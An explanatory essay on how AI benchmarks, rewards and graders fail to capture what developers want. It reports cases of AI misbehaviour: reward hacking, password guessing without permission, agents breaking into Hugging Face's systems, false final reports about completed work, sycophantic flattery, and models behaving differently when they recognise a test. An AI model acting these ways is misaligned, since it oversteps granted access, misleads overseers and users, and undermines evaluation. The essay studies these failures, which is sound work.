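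In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should match each other more closely than they match those from a benchmark for something else. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the match was often no closer. For safety, benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly.

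Neither result proves that a particular test is bad, because two teams may define safety differently and both measure it well, and a model that reasons better may also know more. The evidence against BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, is stronger. When models were ranked by their accuracy on it, the order resembled rankings for reasoning more than rankings for bias. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so a company could announce progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

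Scores can also be too low. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) had physicists review answers marked wrong on six benchmarks, and most of the supposed errors they checked came from bad answer keys, faulty marking or unclear questions. After they corrected the keys and repaired or removed the flawed questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent on one benchmark and from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent on another. Some of the rise may come from removing questions, since the later scores cover only those that remained. Even so, a developer who trusted the original scores might have spent months training a model to solve physics problems it could already solve.

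### Can researchers repair benchmarks?

Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' points, including that developers game benchmarks and that scores don't carry over to the real world. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but "not unfixable".

His defence rests on the difference between scores and rankings. A model that names 80 per cent of the pictures in one collection may name far fewer in another, even a similar one, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. Researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy pictures from the web that was as unlike ImageNet as they could make it, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A benchmark can therefore identify the best method even when its scores mean little by themselves.

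Language models have weakened this defence. Their developers train them on much of the internet, so outsiders don't know how much practice each model has had on a given kind of test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material just before testing it. Suppose model A scores 70 and model B scores 60, but A has already seen thousands of similar questions. After both practise on the same set, A might score 72 and B 80, showing that B was the better learner. Hardt and two colleagues published a paper on this remedy in 2026, listed in ML Anthology as *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

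Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different problem, which the remedy doesn't solve. Suppose a ranking adds up each model's places on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model X comes first and Y second on two of the tasks, while Y comes first and X second on the third. X wins with 4 points to Y's 5. Now two weaker models enter. They come third and fourth on the first two tasks but finish between Y and X on the third, where X drops to fourth. X now has 6 points and Y still has 5, so Y leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way, and that no method of combining rankings is perfect.

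Better methods can make the comparison fairer, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each should count. AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that raising a score is expensive, but that developers know much better how to do that than how to create a meaningful test. Lotfi and colleagues observe that when models outgrow a benchmark, researchers usually make a new one without asking whether the tests are steering the field well.

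### Tasks that a program can mark

Developers use scores in training as well as in rankings. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A model may learn to get high rewards in ways its developer did not intend, but it can't learn by this method without an enormous number of scores.

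This gives developers a strong reason to prefer checkable tasks, whose results they can mark right or wrong cheaply and reliably. Suppose a model needs a million attempts. Marking them costs $100 if a program does it for a hundredth of a cent each, but $20 million if a doctor has to read each one for $20.

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into what he calls the verifier's law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task suits training if it meets five conditions:

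- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- it is possible to check many solutions at once
- the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions by degree, rather than only pass or fail them.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Sudoku is hard to solve but trivial to check. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good.

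Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But he notes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that don't meet them would have difficulty becoming popular. Popular benchmarks can therefore show how well AI does on checkable tasks, but they include too few other tasks to show how much worse it does on those. The reasoning behind the law is more persuasive than this evidence. A model learns more from training when it gets more feedback and more accurate feedback, so progress should be faster on tasks where both are easy to get.

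However, a task needs more than easy checking to attract developers. Sudoku solutions are easy to check, but developers don't pour money into models that solve Sudoku. They do spend heavily on models that write software, which a program can test in seconds, but customers also pay for software. Developers can also make a task checkable if they want it badly enough. Reading someone else's code to see whether it works is slow, so people write good sets of tests to make checking quick. In those cases, developers chose the end before they had a quick way to measure it. The verifier's law most influences what AI is built to do when developers have several valuable ends in view and only some are easy to check. A company that wants to improve both its model's code and its advice to grieving people will see results sooner from work on the code, and may put off the advice year after year without ever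 deciding that it matters less.

### What people can afford to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present an economic model that compares what it costs AI to do each task with what it costs a person to verify the result. The cost to automate is *H* / (*K* × *D*), where *H* is the task's complexity, *K* is the available computing power and *D* is the public and private knowledge AI can draw on. The cost to verify is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is an expert's pay, *t* is the time before the quality of the result becomes clear, and *S* is the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for an error in a program and years for an investment in a new company.

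Suppose *H* is 1,000, *K* is 10 and *D* is 20, so automating the task costs 5. If the expert's pay is 100, the wait is 2 and her experience is 4, verifying it costs 50. Doubling the computing power cuts the cost of automation to 2.5 but leaves the cost of verification at 50. Hiring an expert with twice the experience lowers the verification cost only if she charges less than twice as much. If she charges three times as much, verification costs 75.

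AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person. People verify the result only when verifying it costs less than they are willing to spend. These two conditions divide tasks into four kinds, which Catalini and colleagues name.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

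The "measurability gap" is the share of all tasks that AI can do cheaply, minus the share that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues argue that the gap is growing, because computing power keeps increasing while human time does not. Companies will then find it profitable to use AI for work that nobody checks, and the AI may satisfy the available measures while failing to do what people wanted.

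The gap is an imperfect measure of this danger, because the tasks people can afford to verify may not be the ones AI can do. If AI can cheaply do 60 of 100 tasks and people can afford to verify 50, the gap is 10. But anywhere from 10 to 50 of the tasks AI can do could be too expensive to verify, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The claim that the gap is growing also follows largely from leaving computing power out of the second formula. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could reduce the cost of checking, but warn against using AI to check AI, since the two systems may miss the same errors.

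They also claim that AI widens what people can measure by turning messy material into data. This could help people pursue chosen ends. For example, the clinic director could have an AI system telephone every patient after six months to find out how many had recovered. But the same system could also record how often doctors interrupted patients during consultations. The funder would then have a new figure for every clinic immediately, and might start ranking clinics by it before anyone had asked whether interrupting was bad for patients. Reducing interruptions might then become a default end because existing technique made them easy to count.

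In their model, people start with an intention, and AI serves it badly because nobody has the means to check its work. The difficulty is in pursuing an end people have already chosen, so the measurability gap doesn't by itself show that measurability determines the end. It does explain how a chosen end can stop guiding what AI does even though nobody has given it up.

### Which questions scientists ask

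Some researchers have accused their own field of the McNamara fallacy by name. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that systems meant to carry out research from start to finish depend on people to choose the problem, and that AI leads people to choose worse problems. AI needs large amounts of data and a numerical measure to improve, so researchers who want to use it drift towards problems that offer both.

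Their example is the search for solid materials to carry charge inside batteries. A good material has to conduct ions well, stay stable where it touches other parts of the battery, and be practical to manufacture and recycle. AI tools can propose materials with whatever property a scientist specifies, but no single quantity that is easy to compute covers all of these requirements. A scientist who specifies conductivity because poor conductivity is holding batteries back has chosen her end, but if she typed the same request because the tool handles conductivity well, her end would be a default set by the tool.

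As evidence that this happens widely, Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent reduction in scientists' engagement with one another's work.

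These figures fit the accusation but don't prove it. The first scientists to take up AI may have been energetic people who would have published more anyway. The range of topics shrank, but Bisht and colleagues infer the reason, and fashion or the availability of grants could also draw scientists to the same subjects. Their statement that hard problems with little data "go untouched" is much stronger than a fall of under 5 per cent can support.

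If the narrowing is real, though, nobody chose it, even if every scientist chose her own topic with care. A thousand chemists may each have excellent reasons for working on a question with plenty of data, but none of them decides how many questions chemistry as a whole should leave unstudied. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from most of their argument because a computer can check a proof within seconds.

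### What mathematicians want from a proof

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal have raised a different complaint. They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. According to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026), they issued their joint declaration in September 2026, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. Tao (2026) published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explained that they had written it after a week of discussion because they felt they could not wait for a wider consultation.

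The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) summarised the reasoning of 25 Fields medallists in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for it. A famous problem is a landmark because, in the past, solving it usually meant that someone had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until it could go into a textbook, which might take decades. The medallists feared that producing verdicts of true or false ever faster would destroy the conditions in which ideas grow. They said companies were announcing solutions before anyone had written them up properly or credited earlier work. They also said teachers set problems largely to develop students' ability to do research, which students won't develop if a machine supplies the answer.

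More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but not everyone agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups (the building blocks of a central part of algebra) runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. It may take many people to make sense of what an AI system produces, as it already does for some human work.

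The mathematicians who signed and the AI companies both chose their ends for a reason. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, one of the 25, describes the goal of mathematical research as human understanding. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, the industry is spending so much on theorems because it regards proving them as the key to a more general ability to reason. Mathematics suits this purpose partly because a proof is easy to check, whereas no program can mark a new interpretation of the French Revolution, however much reasoning went into it.

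Mathematicians had long used solving problems as a proxy for understanding themselves, awarding prizes and jobs to people who solved famous ones. The proxy worked well as long as nobody could solve such a problem without understanding a good deal about it. Once AI could, mathematicians had to say whether they had been rewarding solutions or understanding. Most seem to have known it was understanding, which suggests that solving problems had not become their default end. But some who competed for those prizes may have wanted to be first more than they wanted to understand.

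## What does an AI model learn when only part of the end is scored?

When AI began solving famous problems, mathematicians could reply that they had cared about understanding all along. That reply doesn't help a developer who wants understanding but scores only solutions, because reinforcement learning changes a model according to the score.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company sets that score for the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI uses several reward signals to rate each response, for example on whether it is correct, safe or likely to please the user. It combines the weighted ratings into a single reward, then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

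Suppose the reward for writing a program is the number of tests it passes. One response solves the user's problem, while another passes the same tests without solving it. Both earn the same reward, so the update makes both more likely, and the second may become the more common one if the model produces it more easily. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out that in this kind of training a measure is the target by definition. The reward is therefore a target from the first update, whereas a clinic's figures become one only once a funder starts using them.

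### Ten units to divide

An incomplete reward can still do some good. Suppose a model has ten units of effort to divide between two things that people value, *a* and *b*, but its reward counts only *a*. The true value of the result is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of either is therefore worth less than the one before, and a result with almost no *a* or almost no *b* is very bad.

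| *a* (rewarded) | *b* (not rewarded) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If training starts in the first row, the reward and the true value rise together until the split is even. A developer who checked at that point would conclude that the reward was working. Past the even split, the true value falls as *a* rises. The step to the last row adds only 0.09 to *a* but lowers the true value by about 2.3.

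Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that something similar happens in a much wider class of cases. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so the features cannot all keep increasing. The robot changes the world in small steps towards the highest reward it can reach.

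Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use what that frees up to increase a rewarded feature, and get more reward, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second result gives two conditions under which it is. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which is usually the case when returns diminish, as they do in the table. Second, at least one feature missing from the reward must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, the person's wellbeing eventually ends up below any level we choose, whichever features the reward includes and whatever route the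 robot takes.

The damage depends on both conditions. If the true value were *a* + *b*, every split would be worth 10, and ignoring *b* would do no harm. If a rule kept *b* from falling below 2, the true value could never drop below 2.77 from this starting point. The damage also depends on the rewarded and unrewarded things competing for the same resources, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks. The theorem describes where the robot ends up, but real training stops after a limited number of steps, perhaps while pursuing the reward is still raising the true value.

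Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either making the robot leave the missing features as they are or repeatedly changing the reward. The first is hard when nobody has a full list of the missing features. With the second, the person in the table's example would reward *a* until it reached 5 and then switch the robot off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the reward bring steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react.

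But the person in the paper's model can see every feature, including those the reward leaves out. Developers often leave something out because they cannot easily observe it. They would then see only the first column of the table and not know when to stop.

The problem may get worse as AI becomes more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which almost any fixed reward for outcomes leads to catastrophe if the AI is good enough at pursuing it. An untrained robot falls over, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as stopping at *a* = 5 does. The result depends on the reward staying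 fixed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an AI earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, have been benign, and that the designers could usually correct the objective.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI had to make such a correction in 2025. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

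The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

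Changing the weights in a reward can make training favour flattery. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal gives a candid response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the reward, the candid response scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.50. If they make up half, the flattering one does, by 0.65 to 0.60. The flattering response scores higher once the weight on users' ratings passes about 43 per cent, even if nobody decided that flattery is good.

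Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it went ahead with the launch.

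This decision resembles the fallacy Yankelovich described, because OpenAI asked experienced people for their judgement and then gave it less weight than the figures. The company later said this was the wrong call and promised to let such judgements block a launch even when the figures look good.

It is less clear that flattery was a default end. OpenAI lists whether users like a response among the things it wants to reward, so it had chosen to pursue approval to some extent. But its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages flattery. For a few days, the available measures overrode an end that the company had chosen and could state and defend. OpenAI gave no figure for how often the model flattered people, and the explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI itself.

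### Rewards that left out permission

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026), which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. During training, the model practised using a computer, and in a small fraction of the tasks it met a login screen but had not been given a password. The reward depended on finishing the task, not on whether the model had permission to enter, so training favoured attempts that guessed.

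Anthropic then tried its models on other computer tasks that had not shown this flaw in training. Every model it tested tried to guess a password in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 took more serious steps in about 20 per cent of attempts. On another set of unfamiliar tasks, which tested for other kinds of reward hacking, Mythos 5.1's rate of reward hacking was about 15 per cent. Anthropic concludes that the habit had spread from the faulty tasks. That is plausible, but the test had no comparison model that had never practised on those tasks, so we can't tell how much of the guessing came from them.

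The company audited all its computer-use training tasks and found that around half either rewarded this sort of behaviour or left an easy opening for it. It has removed those tasks for now. It had checked the tasks before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find the openings. The same reward can therefore be adequate for one model and faulty for a more capable one.

Successful cheating was much rarer on coding tasks. In one large family of them, about 0.06 per cent of Mythos 5.1's training attempts, or 600 in a million, improperly obtained answers or hidden tests and earned reward for it, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier Claude models. Trying to cheat was far more common. On tasks Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, monitoring flagged 20 to 28 per cent of each model's attempts, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Anthropic cautions that whether trying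 is bad often depends on the context.

Anthropic also looked for attempts in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On comparable tasks, the rate was 0.59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because the monitoring flagged only clear cases. Another Claude model identified rewarded cheating, so the figures omit any kind of cheating it fails to detect.

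Models learn to do most tasks, but they also learn a tendency to satisfy the score by other means when a task is hard or impossible. These rates do not suggest that they learn mainly to cheat.

### Performing for the test

Developers and regulators also test finished models, partly to catch what went wrong in training. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that such oversight encourages model behaviour tailored to the test. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. They say an AI model can come to behave differently during a test without anyone designing it to.

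Outside testers have found some evidence of this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

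Mythos 5.2's system card also has a figure for test awareness. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, which anyone relying on the audit would need to know.

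Running a test does not normally change a model, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they say that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. For the results to change the model, the developer has to train on them or use them to decide which version to keep. Test questions can also get into the training data by accident, as OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4. Keeping the questions secret is only a partial defence, because a model that can recognise a test may act differently in it even if it never trained on that test.

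They propose that the people who run tests should treat the tests as suspect. Regulators would measure safety, fairness and so on separately, without combining the results into one score. Independent reviewers would check whether each measure still tracked what it was meant to, and a benchmark would expire unless somebody revalidated it. When a test stopped working, they would study why before replacing it.

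Separate measures make conflicts visible, but OpenAI could already see that its figures and its testers disagreed. It still needed someone willing to stop the launch over the testers' concerns, even though those looked like weaker evidence than the figures.

Gasser and colleagues' closing example, the Hubble Space Telescope, also shows how measuring AI differs from older measurement problems. Hubble's first pictures were blurred because the instrument that checked its mirror was out of adjustment. A second, independent instrument would have caught the mistake, because a mirror has the same shape whoever measures it. But if a model recognises tests, a second test may go wrong in the same way as the first. Watching models in ordinary use would help more, but methods for doing so were still underdeveloped in March 2026, according to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report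 that Gasser and colleagues cite.

### Narrower models and simpler measures

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) proposes changing what developers build. He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while pursuing a goal they had been given, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that this was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

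Acemoglu suspects that the problem comes from training one general model for many specific jobs. Each round of training uses narrow measures such as task completion or user approval but changes the whole model, so learning to score well at one job may distort how it does the others. He calls the result "distorted intelligence". He would confine models, or applications built on them, to clearly defined fields such as legal work, and judge them by simpler measures that are harder to game.

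Anthropic's password tests fit the first part of this, because guessing appeared well beyond the tasks that had rewarded it. Acemoglu accepts that nobody can be sure of the mechanism, because the models are so complex and opaque. Confining a model would at least limit the damage, since a program that can only read contracts cannot break into another company's computers, whatever its training rewarded.

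The case for simpler measures is weaker. A simple measure is easier to understand, but it usually leaves more out, as the body count did. In the ten-unit example, the simplest reward counts only *a*. Acemoglu's proposal would work best in fields where a simple measure covers nearly the whole end, as winning does in chess. In much legal work, a simple measure covers less of the end. A program could be marked on whether it found every termination clause, but a client may also want to know whether ending the contract is wise.

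Acemoglu also asks whose objectives a model should serve, since the interests of AI companies' leaders differ from those of workers and of people in poorer countries. Better measures cannot settle this, because a company could measure exactly what it chose to pursue and everyone else might still wish it had chosen something different.

### Can a grader score what is hard to measure?

Developers can answer many of these criticisms by including hard-to-measure ends in the reward. They describe what they want in ordinary language, and another model, called a grader, rates responses against that description. OpenAI's reward signals include how well a response fits its Model Spec, and Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a written constitution. This way, tact and candour can count towards the reward even though nobody has a formula for either.

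An imperfect grader can still lead the model to the best response, provided it gives little enough credit for appearance. Suppose the model can also put some of its ten units into *c*, which makes a response look as if it had *b* without adding any. The grader can't fully tell *b* and *c* apart, and rates the response at ln *a* + ln(*b* + *kc*), where *k* is the credit it gives for each unit of *c*. If *k* is 0.5, a unit of *c* raises the rating less than a unit of *b* would. The highest rating then comes from five units each of *a* and *b*, which also gives the highest possible true value, 3.22. If *k* is 2, the highest rating comes from five units each of *a* and *c*. That response is rated 3.91, compared with 3.22 for the best response without *c*, but it contains no *b*, and the true value, ln *a* + ln *b*, falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

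A grader that is sometimes fooled can still do its job well, as long as faking quality is harder for a model than producing it. Older grading software fell far short of this standard. Thomas and Uminsky report that essay-grading programs used in at least 22 American states focused on features like sentence length and vocabulary, so randomly generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well.

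Language models make much better graders. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless by having a model judge its responses against a short list of principles. People who compared the results found it less harmful than assistants trained on human ratings, and about as helpful. With too much training, though, it became overly harsh or added the same stock reassurances to most of its answers to hostile prompts, habits that the grader rated more highly than people did.

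Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and trained other graders to imitate its ratings. As they optimized harder for a high rating from one of these graders, the stand-in's rating rose at first and then fell, like the true value in the table. Larger graders, and graders trained on more data, held up better. Because the stand-in was also a model, the experiment shows how two measures diverge, which may not be exactly how a measure diverges from what people want.

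Models now sometimes reason about the grader. Anthropic found that at the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model mentioned a grader in most of its long coding tasks, even when the prompt hadn't. In tasks meant to improve its values and helpfulness, the rate was about 5 per cent by the end of training. Anthropic doesn't think that most of these cases involved gaming, and the rates on other tasks hardly changed during training. Even so, some of the model's effort could go into guessing what the grader favours. Mythos 5.1, for example, graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

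A fluent model may also mislead a human reader. When peralice's automated graders flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice first thought the graders were faulty, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. On closer inspection, the descriptions did not match the code.

So a grader does become a new proxy, though often a much better one than a count of thumbs. It can cover more of what people want, and people can read the principles and argue about them. But the principles affect training only to the extent that a grader or test detects breaches. OpenAI already had principles against flattery when it released the flattering model, and the company wrote afterwards that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own". The fall in false reports by Claude models is encouraging, but Anthropic does not say how much of it came from written principles or graders. Mythos 5.1 was also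 more likely than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructions called for it and the harm seemed low.

### A society that gets what it can measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described what might happen if this problem spread from single models to whole societies. He pointed out that trial and error is a good way to find out how to get someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is soon visible, but a poor way to find out how to help that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so society would get better at reaching easily measured goals much faster than at reaching others.

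In Christiano's scenario, people use this power to pursue proxies, and at first life improves. Companies make better products to increase profit, and police forces reduce crime to reduce complaints. Later, it becomes easier to manipulate customers and suppress complaints instead. For a while, people notice the problems and fix the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to fix by reasoning about it, so they hand that job to AI as well, and the AI pursues another measurable goal. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

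OpenAI's experience supports the early part of this story, including the repair. It withdrew the flattering model within days because the behaviour was obvious to users. The later part is a forecast, which will come true only if failures become subtler faster than people, with AI's help, get better at noticing them. Finding Fable 5.2's false descriptions of its code took close reading, but an outsider did it in a couple of days.

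*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related scenario. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The changes would also reinforce one another. For example, a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have more reason to listen to them and less reason to listen to voters.

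In Christiano's scenario, society goes wrong because it pursues poor measures of what people want. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hold even if the measures were excellent. If most of a firm's customers were other firms' AI systems, it could know precisely what would improve people's lives and have no reason to provide it. One objection is that pensioners have considerable political influence in many countries, although few of them work. But they live in states that still depend on other people's work and taxes, so their case does not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

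Kulveit and colleagues recommend, among other things, finding ways to track how much influence people still have. Workers' share of national income might be a misleading measure of this, because a government could keep that share high by paying people to do work that nobody needed.
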